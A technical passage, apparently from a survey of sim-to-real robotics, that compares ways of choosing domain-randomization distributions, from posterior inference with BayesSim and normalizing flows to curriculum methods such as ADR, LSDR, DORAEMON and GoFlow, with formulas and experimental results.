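Maximum likelihood therefore returns the wide normal distribution for the two kinds of surface, even with a million measured surfaces. A narrow normal around 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.05, has an average log-density about 34 lower per surface because it gives surfaces near 0.8 almost no density. Training on the narrow normal still produces the better policy for a single attempt, while training on the wide one produces the better policy for the squared-error cost, so a high likelihood is a reliable guide only for some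 tasks.

A uniform distribution fails differently because it has zero density outside its interval. Any real value that falls there makes the divergence infinite, so the best fit is the shortest interval that contains every value that occurs. For the controller whose delay is usually 10 milliseconds but sometimes 40, that interval runs from 10 to 40. Its mean is 25 milliseconds, but the actual mean delay is 13.

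When the data are recordings of motion, the distribution is fitted to match next states, so its estimates of the parameters' mean and covariance may be wrong. DROPO also assumes a normal distribution in the likelihood, where it reduces the simulated next states to their mean and covariance. Even if p_φ had two peaks to represent two groups of machines that respond to an action in distinct ways, the likelihood would still treat the simulated responses as one normal distribution. Its density could be highest at a response that neither group produces.

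## Inferring a posterior with a flexible density estimator

Simulation-based inference runs the simulator many times and trains a neural network to turn a recording of the real system into a posterior over the domain parameters. It does not restrict the posterior to a simple family, like those that SimOpt, BayRn and DROPO fit, so the posterior can have several peaks or a curved shape. It also does not need DROPO's normal likelihood.

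A posterior also estimates something different from a maximum-likelihood fit. It describes what to believe about the one set of parameters that produced the recording, while a maximum-likelihood fit can have no spread even when those parameters are still uncertain.

### From simulated runs to a posterior

Bayes' rule gives the posterior in terms of the prior p(ξ) and the likelihood of the recorded data x:

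p(ξ | x) ∝ p(x | ξ) p(ξ)

The likelihood for a physics engine usually can't be written down, but each run with parameters ξ produces a sample from it. An older approach, approximate Bayesian computation, draws parameters from the prior, runs the simulator, and keeps only the parameters whose results are close to the real measurements. This wastes most of the runs. For example, if half the runs are close enough on each of 12 independent measurements, only one in 4,096 is close enough on all 12.

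The method in *BayesSim*, by Ramos, Possas and Fox, learns from every run:

1. Choose a prior, usually a uniform interval for each parameter.
2. Draw a parameter vector ξₙ, run a fixed policy in the simulator with those parameters, and record the states and actions. Repeat this N times.
3. Reduce each recording to a short list of numbers, xₙ.
4. Train a network that takes x and outputs a density q(ξ | x) over the parameters. Training raises the average log-density of the parameters that actually produced each run, (1/N) Σₙ log q(ξₙ | xₙ).
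5. Run the same policy on the real system, compute its summary and feed it to the network. The output is the estimated posterior.
6. Train a new policy with ordinary domain randomization, drawing ξ from this posterior.

Step 4 works because, among simulated runs with the same summary, the parameters follow the posterior for that summary. With unlimited runs, the average log-density equals a constant minus the average KL divergence from the true posterior to q, so it is highest when q matches the true posterior.

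The summary limits what the network can learn. Ramos and colleagues computed the change in each state variable from one step to the next, then summarized these changes by their means, their variances and their dot products with the actions. For a cart-pole, with four state variables and one action, that gives 12 numbers. The network can't distinguish two carts with the same 12 numbers, even if their full recordings differ. A second network could learn to produce the summary instead, but Ramos and colleagues warn that it might pick up peculiarities of the simulator that real recordings lack.

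### BayesSim's mixture of normal distributions

BayesSim represents the posterior as a mixture of K normal distributions:

q(ξ | x) = Σₖ αₖ(x) · N(ξ; μₖ(x), Σₖ(x))

The weights αₖ are positive and add up to 1. A mixture density network computes the weights, means and variances from the summary. Each covariance matrix Σₖ is diagonal, so the parameters are independent within a component. The mixture can still represent dependence if several components lie along a slanted or curved band. Ramos and colleagues consider the diagonal form not too restrictive if there are enough components.

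The engineer may draw the training runs from a proposal, a distribution narrower than the prior, to get more runs near the right parameters. The network then learns the posterior multiplied by the ratio of proposal to prior, so the engineer has to divide by that ratio. With a uniform prior and a normal proposal of variance v₀, the division changes a component's variance from v to 1/(1/v − 1/v₀). The correction fails if v is greater than v₀, because the new variance is negative, and this can happen when the network's estimate is poor.

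In one demonstration, Ramos and colleagues inferred the mass and length of a cart-pole's pole, with a uniform prior from 0.1 to 2.0 on each. They trained the network on 1,000 simulated runs and used ten more, simulated at the true values, in place of real data. The posterior had several peaks because a light, long pole and a heavy, short one can move alike.

They measured accuracy by the posterior's log-density at the true parameter value, which is easiest to judge against the prior's. The uniform prior from 0.1 to 2.0 has a log-density of −0.64. The version of BayesSim with random Fourier features, which feeds the summary through a fixed set of random waves, reached 0.97 for the pole's mass but only −0.61 for its length. If these figures use the parameters' original units, the posterior density at the true value was about five times the prior density for mass and almost equal to it for length.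 For one link length of a simulated two-link pendulum, all four methods they compared gave the true value a lower density than the uniform prior did. The joint posterior can still be informative in such cases by ruling out combinations of parameters.

They then compared policies trained on the prior with policies trained on the posterior:

- On the cart-pole, with 100 parameter vectors drawn from each distribution, the posterior gave a clearly more robust policy, especially at the true values. Its results also varied less between training runs.
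- In a pushing task, a simulated robot arm moved an object across a table with unknown friction, uniform between 0.1 and 1.0 under the prior. The prior worked remarkably well, because the arm could correct its errors.
- In a sliding task, the arm usually had only one chance to hit a puck toward a target. The policy trained on the prior did poorly at every friction value, and the one trained on the posterior earned more near the true value.

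The difference between pushing and sliding fits the argument that the distribution matters most when a policy must commit to an action before it can react. But these experiments provide little evidence about which family of distributions to choose. Friction was the only unknown in both arm tasks, and the posterior concentrated around the true value, which a narrow normal distribution could also have done. Ramos and colleagues didn't train a policy on a normal distribution fitted to the same posterior, which would have isolated the effect of the distribution's shape. The "real" systems were also copies of the simulator, so some parameter value always reproduced them exactly.

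### A normalizing flow and repeated rounds

Muratore, Gruner and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Posterior Domain Randomization*, replaced the mixture with a normalizing flow and tested the result on real machines. A normalizing flow turns normally distributed random numbers into parameter values by invertible steps. For a pendulum with unknown length and mass, one step of the kind they used could be

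length = m₁(x) + s₁(x) · z₁

mass = m₂(length, x) + s₂(length, x) · z₂

where z₁ and z₂ are independent standard normal numbers and the network supplies the functions m and s, with s positive. Because m₂ can depend on the length in any way, the mass can follow a curve as the length changes. Further steps, with the parameters in a different order, produce more complicated shapes. The density remains easy to compute. Its logarithm is the log-density of z₁ and z₂ minus log s₁ and log s₂.

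The full method alternates between inference and policy training:

1. Train a first policy on the prior.
2. Run it on the real device a few times.
3. Draw parameters from the current posterior (at first the prior), simulate the same policy with them, and update the flow. Repeat for several rounds, so that later simulations concentrate on plausible parameters.
4. Continue training the policy on the new posterior, then return to step 2.

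From the second round on, the simulated parameters come from a proposal distribution instead of the prior. The training objective includes the ratio of proposal to prior, so the flow learns the posterior directly and its output doesn't have to be divided by that ratio afterward.

On fast machines, a simulated trajectory soon diverges from the real one even with good parameters. Muratore and colleagues therefore reset the simulated state to the recorded state at regular intervals, every 200 time steps in their plots for a fast pendulum. This technique needs the full state and a simulator that can start from it, so black-box access to the simulator is not enough. DROPO has the same requirements, though it compares much shorter stretches.

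The first test was a simulated pendulum with unknown mass m and length l. Its motion depends mostly on ml², so many pairs of values fit the data about equally well. These pairs form a curved band, which both BayesSim and the flow found, though the flow found it more cleanly. Independent distributions for mass and length can't represent this band, just as they can't represent the correlation between motor strength and payload. The band is a straight line in log m and log l, so an engineer who knew the equation could fit it well with a joint normal distribution over the logarithms, without a neural network.

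The second test used a real robot playing mini golf, which hit a ball past two rails. Ten parameters were unknown, including the ball's mass, radius and rolling friction and each rail's position and angle. The posterior for each angle should have two peaks, because a rail looks the same after half a turn. Both methods found these peaks, but only the flow found the correlation between a rail's two position coordinates. Simulations with parameters from the flow's posterior had an error of 0.007 relative to the recorded motion, compared with 0.022 for BayesSim and 0.086 for the nominal values. These figures come from the best experiment with each method.

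The two peaks describe the same physical rail, so a policy would behave identically under either. A normal distribution fitted to both would be worse than either peak alone, because it would center on a rail turned sideways. But limiting the prior to half a turn would remove the second peak and most of the need for a flexible density.

The third test trained policies to swing up and balance a real pendulum at the end of a rotating arm. Nine parameters were unknown. Bayesian linear regression, a classical alternative, works only for constants that the equations of motion let it separate, so it left out gravity and two motor constants. Returns above about 1,400 count as success:

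| | Flow | BayesSim | Bayesian linear regression | Data-sheet values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of simulated motion | 0.263 | 0.295 | 0.446 | 0.384 |
| Return in simulation | 934 ± 935 | 131 ± 357 | 2,050 ± 300 | 2,130 ± 50 |
| Return on the real pendulum | 2,020 ± 180 | 1,110 ± 760 | 328 ± 144 | 110 ± 33 |

The policies with the highest simulated returns failed on the hardware, so a high return in simulation didn't mean a policy would transfer. The flow did best on the real pendulum, in a test of five policies with ten runs each. Muratore and colleagues credit its inference method, but they changed the density and the training procedure together, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the flow's shape contributed.

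### How much of the family remains

Mixtures and flows are still parametric families, with a larger φ than a normal distribution has, so Muratore and colleagues are, strictly speaking, wrong to say that their method does not restrict the distribution to a specific family. For a given recording, a BayesSim mixture with K components over d environment parameters has K(2d + 1) − 1 free numbers. With ten components and 15 parameters, that is 309, compared with 30 for independent normal distributions. For a flow, φ is the network's weights, and the family is far larger.

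A flow of this kind transforms a single normal distribution continuously, so it always leaves a little probability between two separate peaks. Training therefore draws a few parameter values that the data don't support. This error is much smaller than that of a normal distribution, which places its single peak between the two, and adding layers can reduce it further.

This method fits the density to simulated runs, whereas the kernel density estimate needed a separate robot for each sample. An engineer with enough computing time can therefore generate the samples that a flexible density requires. The engineer uses the real recording only once, as the input to the trained network.

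A more flexible density does not remove the need for a prior, which is usually a uniform box set by hand. Ramos and colleagues used uniform intervals for all 11 parameters in their tests. The choice of a uniform prior also affects the posterior inside the box. Suppose the data show only that a pendulum with mass m and length l has ml² = 1, and the prior allows lengths from 0.5 to 2 and masses from 0.25 to 4. With uniform priors, the posterior density of the length is proportional to 1/l², which puts two thirds of the probability on lengths below 1, while with log-uniform priors it is proportional to 1/l, which puts half there. More recordings of the same kind can't remove this dependence on the prior, because every combination of mass and length with ml² = 1 predicts the same motion.

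Either posterior is fine if the policy will only encounter motion that depends on ml². But if it must also lift the pendulum, the mass matters on its own, and the engineer's choice of scale partly determines the distribution of masses used in training. In the extreme case of the golf ball, mass has no effect on ideal rolling, so the correct posterior for the mass is the prior.

### When the true value is outside the prior

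A posterior can't put probability where the prior has none, because p(ξ) = 0 makes the product in Bayes' rule zero. The network's training data also contains no examples from outside the prior's limits. The tails of a normal mixture can extend past those limits, which is how BayesSim predicted a negative mass in DROPO's tests, but any probability there is extrapolated rather than based on evidence. If the true value is outside the limits, the posterior tends to concentrate near the closest edge.

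Kamaras, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2025), in *Posterior-driven Heuristic Support Adaptation in a Probabilistic Treatment of Real2Sim2Real*, treat this pile-up as a signal to widen the box. They first studied a simulated population of predators and prey with four unknown rates. When the prior excluded the true values of two rates, the estimates of the other two also got worse, even though their ranges were adequate. A normalizing flow had the same problem in a similar test, despite being a more flexible density.

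Starting with the widest possible box has its own cost. Many extreme parameter values make the predator–prey simulation fail, and a deformable object that is too soft can make a physics engine's mesh collapse. Wide ranges therefore waste runs, and they also made it harder for the network to learn a reliable posterior. Kamaras and colleagues instead tried three rules for adjusting the box after each round of inference:

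- *EDGE* extends a side if enough posterior probability lies near it.
- *MODE* extends a side if the posterior's peaks are close to it and moving toward it.
- *CENTRE* keeps the width fixed and moves the box so that its middle is at the weighted average of the peaks.

EDGE had the smallest overall error on the predator–prey problem, while MODE was hard to tune and did almost as badly as no adjustment. In the main settings, if more than 0.5 percent of the probability was in the outermost 10 percent of the range on either side, EDGE extended that side by 20 percent of the range, up to a physical limit. This threshold is low enough that a normal posterior centered in the range would trigger an extension on both sides if its standard deviation were more than about 16 percent of the range.

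The main experiment used a robot arm that whipped a silicone strip at a stack of six cubes to knock off only the top one. The unknowns were the strip's length and its stiffness in the simulator. The initial box covered lengths from 195 to 305 mm and stiffnesses from 1,000 to 50,000 pascals, and EDGE could extend it to 50 to 350 mm and 500 to 500,000 pascals. For each of four real strips, Kamaras and colleagues ran 15 rounds of inference with 100 new simulations per round, once with the fixed box and once with EDGE. They then trained one policy on each of the eight posteriors, another on the original uniform box and another at its midpoint. They ran each policy four times on each real strip, for 160 real runs, and did another 40 runs with a simulated strip.

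They conclude that EDGE improved performance on three of the four strips. The exception was a short, very soft strip that the original box already covered well. Including the longest strip among the three is generous, because its adapted policy moved it usefully but too slowly to fully affect the top cubes. Small differences could also be due to chance, since there were four runs per combination and each policy was trained on only 12 parameter draws.

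All four strips were between 200 and 290 mm long, within the original box, but the posterior for the 290 mm strip was still concentrated near the upper limit of 305 mm. Kamaras and colleagues point out that the parameters that best reproduce an object's behavior may differ from its true properties, and the strip's length may be an example. If so, widening the box helps the simulator compensate for an error elsewhere, much as DROPO's fit compensated for the wrong torso mass.

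### When no parameter value is right

Some simulator errors remain no matter which parameter values we choose. For example, a motor's torque depends on the battery's voltage, which falls under load and changes with the battery's temperature and age. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators rarely model this dependence, and no constant value for motor strength can reproduce it throughout a run.

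If the simulator leaves out a real force, the posterior can be narrow and wrong. Suppose a puck has a true friction coefficient of 0.10. Friction slows it at 0.98 meters per second squared, and a drag force missing from the simulator adds another 0.20. An engineer measures the total deceleration 100 times, with a random error of standard deviation 0.05 each time. The simulator can match these measurements only with a higher friction coefficient, so the posterior centers on 0.12 with a standard deviation of about 0.0005. The true value is 40 standard deviations away, and more data would make the posterior narrower without moving it toward the true value.

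A policy for the same puck might still work, because the simulator predicts its deceleration correctly even with the wrong friction. If the puck's mass doubles and the drag force stays the same, the real deceleration falls to 1.08, but the simulator still predicts 1.18.

A neural estimator adds a second problem, because it has to extrapolate when a real recording looks unlike every simulated one. There is then no guarantee that its output is close even to the exact posterior for the wrong model. Muratore and colleagues got such a recording from a real pendulum. None of the simulator settings they drew reproduced the measured motion between the third and fourth second of the swing-up. They concluded that the equations were missing some effect, although their policy still succeeded.

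### Inferring the simulator's error too

Yu and Liu (2026), in *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation*, include the missing effects among the unknowns. In their model, the next state is

next state = simulator(state, action; ξ) + residual(state, action) + noise

They infer ξ and the residual together. The residual has two parts, a correction to the robot's simulated state and a correction to the terrain map that the robot builds from its sensors.

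In the puck example, a residual of this kind would make the posterior less certain and more accurate. If the engineer allows an unexplained deceleration between 0 and 0.3, with a uniform prior, the posterior for friction becomes roughly uniform from 0.09 to 0.12, which now includes the true value. But its width comes from the range the engineer chose for the residual, because the data determine only the sum of the two effects. Yu and Liu acknowledge that a short recording may not determine the parameters and residuals uniquely, and advise against treating them as measured physical properties.

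They estimate the physical parameters with flow matching, a newer method related to normalizing flows. Each training example pairs a random noise vector with a parameter vector from a simulated run. Given the recording, a network learns the velocity that would move the noise vector to the parameter vector in a straight line. To sample from the posterior, the computer starts with new noise and follows the learned velocities. The priors are again uniform and set by hand. For a four-legged robot, each mass is multiplied by a factor between 0.01 and 5.

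For a test with known answers, Yu and Liu trained the estimators in one physics engine and used another as the real world. Five robots, each on flat and rough ground, gave ten settings with 9 to 39 unknown physical parameters. Their method gave the true parameters the highest log-density in all ten. The comparisons also show how much depends on the summary:

| Density and summary | Humanoid, flat | Humanoid, rough | Wheeled robot, flat | Wheeled robot, rough |
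|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, random Fourier features | −10.52 | −13.27 | 0.64 | −1.20 |
| Flow matching, random Fourier features | −2.61 | −3.33 | 0.06 | −1.29 |
| Mixture, learned summary | −2.52 | −3.42 | 0.22 | −1.17 |
| Flow matching, learned summary | −1.03 | −2.64 | 1.21 | 0.69 |

Flow matching beat a mixture of ten normal distributions in all ten settings with the learned summary, but the mixture won seven of the ten with random Fourier features. A more flexible density therefore helped reliably only when the network had a good summary of the recording.

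On hardware, a wheeled robot with a broken front axle had to drive a figure eight over snow, mud and wet grass. Each controller made 27 outdoor attempts:

| Controller | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Full method | 70% |
| Without the residual | 52% |
| BayesSim-style mixture | 48% |
| Fine-tuning on real data alone | 26% |

Adapting in a calibrated simulator clearly helped. The evidence that the residual helped is weaker, since the difference between 70 and 52 percent is only five attempts and could be chance. But the residual reduced jerky turning by more than half, and removing it lowered the return in all ten simulated settings.

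Yu and Liu sometimes adjust the draws from their inferred posterior before training on them. A second policy, trained to raise the simulated return, can pull each draw toward the posterior's mean. This speeds up learning when the posterior is very wide, but it favors easier environments. It can also undo the benefit of a flexible shape, because the mean of a posterior with two separate peaks lies between them, at a value the data may have ruled out.

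### Correcting the recording instead

Another approach leaves the simulator unchanged and alters the real recording before inference. *Information-Preserving Domain Transfer with Unlabeled Data in Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) trains one network to make simulated recordings look real and another to make real recordings look simulated. Because a convincing translation could still change the features that reveal the parameters, Jang, Jeong and colleagues also translate simulated recordings to the real style and back, and train both networks so that the known original parameters still get a high posterior density.

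Their tests included a simulated pendulum with damping that the inference model ignored, and a physical wind tunnel in which the unknown was the position of a hatch. The first number in each cell is the error of the posterior mean, and the second is the log-density at the true value:

| | Ordinary neural posterior | With translated recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.77; −49.9 | 0.29; −4.3 |
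| Wind tunnel | 7.77; −43.0 | 4.10; −10.0 |

A log-density of −43 means that the ordinary posterior had practically excluded the true parameters. Translation raised the log-density to −10, a large improvement but still very low. On an epidemic model with only a slight error, the ordinary posterior was as accurate as the corrected one and gave the true parameters a somewhat higher density, so the correction is worthwhile mainly when the simulator is clearly wrong.

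The remedies differ in the real data they need. Jang and colleagues describe two earlier methods, RoPE and FRISBI, that require some real recordings with known parameters. Their own method needs only recordings with unknown parameters, but it assumes that the real recordings have the same overall distribution as the translated simulated ones, which are drawn from the whole prior. If all the real recordings come from one robot, they share one parameter vector, and matching the distributions could train the network to spread that robot's recordings across the entire prior. The method therefore suits a fleet of robots better than a single one, and the prior should still resemble the fleet's true parameter distribution. None of the tests involved training a policy.

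### One robot and a fleet

The posterior from one robot's data describes uncertainty about that robot, not variation across robots. In the fleet with two wheel suppliers, enough data from a cart with friction near 0.012 gives a narrow posterior around that value. Training only on samples from this posterior would leave out the half of the fleet with friction near 0.028, even though the posterior is correct for the cart that supplied the data.

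Pooling the data as if they came from one cart is worse. With 100 friction measurements, half from each kind of cart and each with an error of 0.004, the posterior centers on 0.020, a friction that no cart has, with a standard deviation of only 0.0004. BayesSim averages the summaries of ten runs, which carries the same risk if the runs come from different machines.

It is better to infer a posterior for each cart separately and average the posteriors. If each posterior has a standard deviation of 0.002, the average keeps two clear peaks, but each peak is wider than the real variation around it because the average includes the uncertainty about every cart. Using this average as the new prior and repeating the calculation gradually removes the extra width. This requires data from many carts, because with only a few, the result mostly describes the ones the engineer measured.

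Transfer between individual objects can be unpredictable, as it was with the silicone strips. The policy that Kamaras and colleagues trained on the adapted posterior for the longest strip was most useful on the second longest. On the longest strip, a policy trained for a strip 90 mm shorter earned the top reward in two of four runs, though only one of the four runs looked useful to the experimenters.

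## Distributions shaped by what the policy can already solve

Fitting a normal distribution or a posterior requires recordings of the real system, but some other methods don't need them. These methods start training in a narrow range of simulated environments and widen that range as the policy improves, so the policy's performance determines the training distribution. The idea is that a policy that works in as many environments as possible has the best chance of working in the real one.

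### Uniform intervals tested at their edges

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, introduced automatic domain randomization (ADR) to train a robot hand at OpenAI. Each parameter has its own uniform interval, which starts as a single calibrated value. ADR then repeats three steps:

1. Draw all parameters from their current intervals, then pick one parameter at random and set it to the lower or upper edge of its interval.
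2. Run the policy in that simulator and save the score for that edge.
3. When an edge has enough scores, average them. If the average reaches an upper threshold, move the edge outward by a fixed step. If it falls to a lower threshold, move the edge inward.

Episodes without an edge test draw every parameter from its interval and are used only for training. The edge tests also supply training data, so the policy sees edge values more often than it would under a uniform distribution. With ten parameters and edge tests in half of all episodes, each parameter is exactly at an edge in 5 percent of episodes.

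The learned distribution always covers a box, even if the solvable environments don't form one. Suppose the ranges of two parameters, x and y, start at zero and can only extend upward. The policy succeeds whenever x + y is at most 1, and each range stops growing once the policy fails half of the tests at its upper bound. Both ranges then end at 2/3. The policy fails in one corner of this box, which contains one in eight of the sampled environments, and the box leaves out 22 percent of the environments that the policy could solve.

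Akkaya and colleagues tested two tasks on the real hand. In one, the hand turned a block to a series of target orientations. In the other, it turned the faces of a Rubik's cube, following a sequence of moves from a separate solver. Each figure below is an average over ten trials:

| Training distribution | Block: targets reached in a row (maximum 50) | Cube: moves completed (43 for a full solve) |
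|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| ADR, similar training time | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| ADR, longest run | 32.0 | 26.8 |

The longest run completed all 43 moves in two of its ten trials. It also trained for months on more computers, so its lead over the hand-set ranges is not due to ADR alone. The middle row is a fairer comparison, but the hand-set ranges came from OpenAI's earlier block project, and nobody had retuned them for the modified hand and simulator. The policy from that project had dropped from 18.8 targets to 4.0 on the new setup. Freshly tuned ranges might have done better, although ADR is meant to make such tuning unnecessary.

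Gradual widening itself sped up learning. When Akkaya and colleagues trained new policies in simulation with the intervals fixed at widths that ADR had reached, the policies learned more slowly than with ADR, and those trained on the widest intervals learned slowest.

ADR is still in use, sometimes in a reduced form. *ADEPT* (2026) widens the ranges for an object's mass and friction whenever the success rate passes a threshold, but only up to limits that the researchers set in advance, which for mass is three times the nominal value. The policy's success therefore controls only how fast the ranges grow toward those limits.

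### A normal distribution weighted by return

LSDR, by Mozifian, Gamboa Higuera and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies*, replaces the box with a joint normal distribution. The engineer first sets a wide uniform distribution u(ξ), which may include impossible environments. While the policy trains, LSDR adjusts the mean and covariance φ to

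maximize over φ:  E_{ξ∼u}[ J(π, ξ) · log p_φ(ξ) ] − α · D_KL(u‖p_φ)

The first term moves probability toward environments with high returns. The second keeps the distribution from shrinking to a few easy ones. Each update draws K environments ξᵢ, measures the policy's return in each, and takes a gradient step of size λ:

φ ← φ + λ [ (1/K) Σᵢ J(π, ξᵢ) ∇ log p_φ(ξᵢ) − α ∇ D_KL(u‖p_φ) ]

Apart from a constant, −D_KL(u‖p_φ) is the average of log p_φ(ξ) under u. The objective therefore equals

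E_{ξ∼u}[ (J(π, ξ) + α) · log p_φ(ξ) ] + constant

This is a maximum-likelihood fit that weights each environment by J + α. If all the weights are positive, the best normal distribution has the weighted mean and covariance of the environments in the box. It can therefore peak in the middle of a range even if the policy does well only at the ends.

The formula also limits how wide the distribution can become. If the policy does equally well everywhere, the normal distribution widens only until its variance matches that of the uniform distribution, and at that point it is still far from flat. *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* reports this kind of plateau in its tests of LSDR and attributes it to the maximum-likelihood form of the objective.

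Mozifian and colleagues tested LSDR on two simulated walking machines, Hopper and Half-Cheetah, with policies that received the true parameters as input. The learned distributions gave better policies than the fixed uniform ones. In tests with one random parameter at a time, they used a histogram with 100 bins instead of a normal distribution. When they evaluated the policy only in environments drawn from the histogram, the histogram collapsed, because values that had become rare were no longer tested. Drawing the test environments from u solved this, and they report that the normal version did not need the change.

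The histogram for Hopper's torso size shrank from between −0.1 and 0.2 to between 0.0015 and 0.09, which removed every negative size. The histogram for friction shrank from between −3 and 10 to between −3 and 3. Negative friction is physically impossible, but LSDR kept it because the simulator accepts it and the policy could evidently still earn reward.

### Maximum entropy with a required success rate

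DORAEMON, the method in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, separates the two goals that LSDR adds together. It makes the distribution as wide as possible, provided that the policy still succeeds often enough. Its measure of width is the entropy,

H(p) = −E_{ξ∼p}[ log p(ξ) ]

which, inside a fixed box, is highest for the uniform distribution. The engineer defines success, for example as a return above some threshold, and sets a required success rate α. Each update then solves

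maximize over φ′:  H(p_φ′)  subject to  P(success under φ′) ≥ α  and  D_KL(p_φ′‖p_φ) ≤ ε

The limit ε prevents sudden jumps. DORAEMON gives each parameter an independent beta distribution on a preset interval, starting with a narrow peak. It estimates the success rate under a new φ′ without running any new episodes, by reweighting the K episodes that the policy has just trained on:

P(success under φ′) ≈ (1/K) Σₖ [ p_φ′(ξₖ) / p_φ(ξₖ) ] · successₖ

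where successₖ is 1 or 0. An environment that is twice as likely under φ′ counts twice. Every episode therefore helps to update every parameter, whereas an ADR edge test informs only one edge.

If DORAEMON's distribution could take any shape, the one it would reach for a fixed policy would depend on s, the share of the box that the policy can solve. If s is at least α, the distribution is uniform over the whole box. Otherwise, it spreads probability α evenly over the solvable region and the remaining 1 − α evenly over the rest of the box. With s = 0.2 and α = 0.5, a solvable environment has four times the probability density of an unsolvable one. Independent beta distributions can only approximate this two-level shape, and they do so poorly if the solvable region is slanted or in several pieces.

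The experiments used α = 0.5, so up to half of the training episodes could fail. On Hopper, the resulting policies worked on more of the box than policies trained with α = 0.9, probably because the distribution could grow wider. DORAEMON did better than ADR, LSDR and a fixed uniform distribution on six simulated benchmark tasks.

It also did best when a real robot arm had to push a box with an unknown center of mass to within 3 cm of a target. The simulator had 17 random parameters. Ten policies per method each made three attempts on the real robot:

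| Method | Success in simulation, over all the ranges | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 15% | 4 of 30 |
| Fixed uniform | 0.02% | 0 of 30 |
| ADR | 30% | 8 of 30 |
| LSDR | 38% | 14 of 30 |
| DORAEMON | 67% | 18 of 30 |

DORAEMON beat LSDR by only four attempts on the real robot, which could be chance. The failure of fixed uniform randomization is much clearer, since none of its ten policies learned anything useful. However, the researchers centered the three adaptive methods' initial distributions on low joint friction and damping, which made early learning easier.

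In a rare direct test of the distribution family, the same work compares DORAEMON's beta distributions with independent normal distributions, redrawing any value that falls outside the box. Success rates over the whole box were generally similar. The normal version may do worse near the corners, because its peak concentrates training near the middle. On these tasks, though, the rule for widening the distribution seems to have mattered more than its family.

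Widening the distribution too far can hurt performance. In the pushing task and two of the benchmarks, performance dropped as the distribution became nearly uniform, so the researchers kept the best policy found during training. If the success rate falls below α, DORAEMON searches for a nearby distribution with the highest estimated success rate. This usually restores the required rate, but training in easier environments can make the policy worse in harder ones.

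In *HORIZON*, Bai, Lu and colleagues (2026) address forgetting by restoring a saved policy whenever widening a parameter range fails. They train four-legged robots and widen the ranges for one group of parameters at a time. A wider range counts as mastered only if the robot walks well in it and still performs almost as well as before in the last mastered range. After a failure, they restore the saved policy and may try a range whose limit is 40 percent of the way from the mastered limit to the failed one. Without the saved policies, training failed on the hardest ranges, and it also failed when those ranges applied from the start.

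Widening the ranges of more parameters did not always produce better policies. Policies trained by widening only four of the seven groups of parameters succeeded 36.8 percent of the time on a simulated test that varied all seven at once, compared with 28.1 percent for policies trained by widening all seven. Bai and colleagues suggest that the three extra groups used up training that the harder groups needed. They deliberately set the test ranges beyond realistic conditions, so the percentages don't predict how often a real robot would succeed.

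### GoFlow

Curtis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills*, use a normalizing flow as the training distribution. Neural posterior methods fit such flows to describe what a recording implies about the parameters. Their method, GoFlow, has no recording and shapes the flow only by how well the policy performs. It solves

maximize over p and π:  E_{ξ∼p}[ J(π, ξ) ] + α · H(p) − β · D_KL(p_old‖p)

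The first term favors environments with high returns, the second favors variety, and the third slows changes from the previous distribution p_old.

For a fixed policy, the first two terms have a simple solution if p can take any shape:

p(ξ) ∝ exp( J(π, ξ) / α )

The third term affects only how the distribution reaches its final form, since it is zero once p stops changing. If two environments differ in return by α points, the one with the higher return is about 2.7 times as likely. A large α makes the distribution nearly uniform, while a small α concentrates it on the easiest environments. DORAEMON counts all successes equally, but GoFlow still gives more probability to environments with higher returns.

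A flow can come close to this solution even when the solvable region has an irregular shape. GoFlow uses a neural spline flow, whose invertible steps are smooth increasing curves built from short pieces. A neural network sets the position and height of the points where the pieces meet. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Draw environments from the flow and train the policy in them.
2. Draw B other environments uniformly from the whole box and measure the policy's return in each.
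3. Take 100 gradient steps on the flow's weights to increase the objective.

The third step needs the average return under the flow, but the test environments come from a uniform distribution. GoFlow corrects for this by importance sampling, which weights each return by the ratio of the two densities. The uniform density is 1/V, where V is the volume of the box, so

E_{ξ∼p}[ J(π, ξ) ] ≈ (V/B) · Σᵢ p(ξᵢ) · J(π, ξᵢ)

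It also estimates the entropy from uniform test draws. These draws cover regions that the flow rarely samples, and Mozifian and colleagues' histogram collapsed because such regions were overlooked. But uniform draws become inefficient with many parameters. If the flow concentrates on half of each parameter's range, one uniform draw in 32 lands there with five parameters, but only one in about 33 million with 25.

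The extra flexibility helps in a toy problem where an agent sits at a random point in a plane and earns a reward for guessing its position. The agent can't move, and its sensor works well only near a few points arranged in a ring or a line. The solvable environments therefore form separate patches, and the center of the ring is not solvable. GoFlow's distribution matched the patches. ADR can learn only a box, and LSDR only one ellipse-shaped hump. DORAEMON uses an independent distribution for each coordinate, so it can't represent which values belong together. If the only two patches are at (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8), even two-peaked independent distributions would put half of their draws at (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2), where the agent fails.

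### Coverage, worst outcomes and real gears

Curtis and colleagues compared the methods on five standard simulated machines and on a robot arm that inserts a gear onto a shaft. Their main measure is coverage, the share of 4,096 environments drawn uniformly from the box in which the policy's return passes a set threshold. The results are averages over five training runs:

| Method | Cart-pole | Ant | Quadcopter | Quadruped | Humanoid | Gears |
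|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.086 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Fixed uniform | 0.060 | 0.014 | 0.000 | 0.012 | 0.195 | 0.000 |
| ADR | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.070 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| LSDR | 0.103 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.176 | 0.000 |
| DORAEMON | 0.015 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.029 | 0.000 | 0.012 |
| GoFlow | 0.138 | 0.056 | 0.010 | 0.275 | 0.274 | 0.035 |

GoFlow has the highest average in every column, but only its leads on the cart-pole and the quadruped are large compared with the variation between runs. Its lead of 0.079 over uniform sampling on the humanoid could easily be chance, since the standard errors are 0.076 for GoFlow and 0.044 for uniform sampling.

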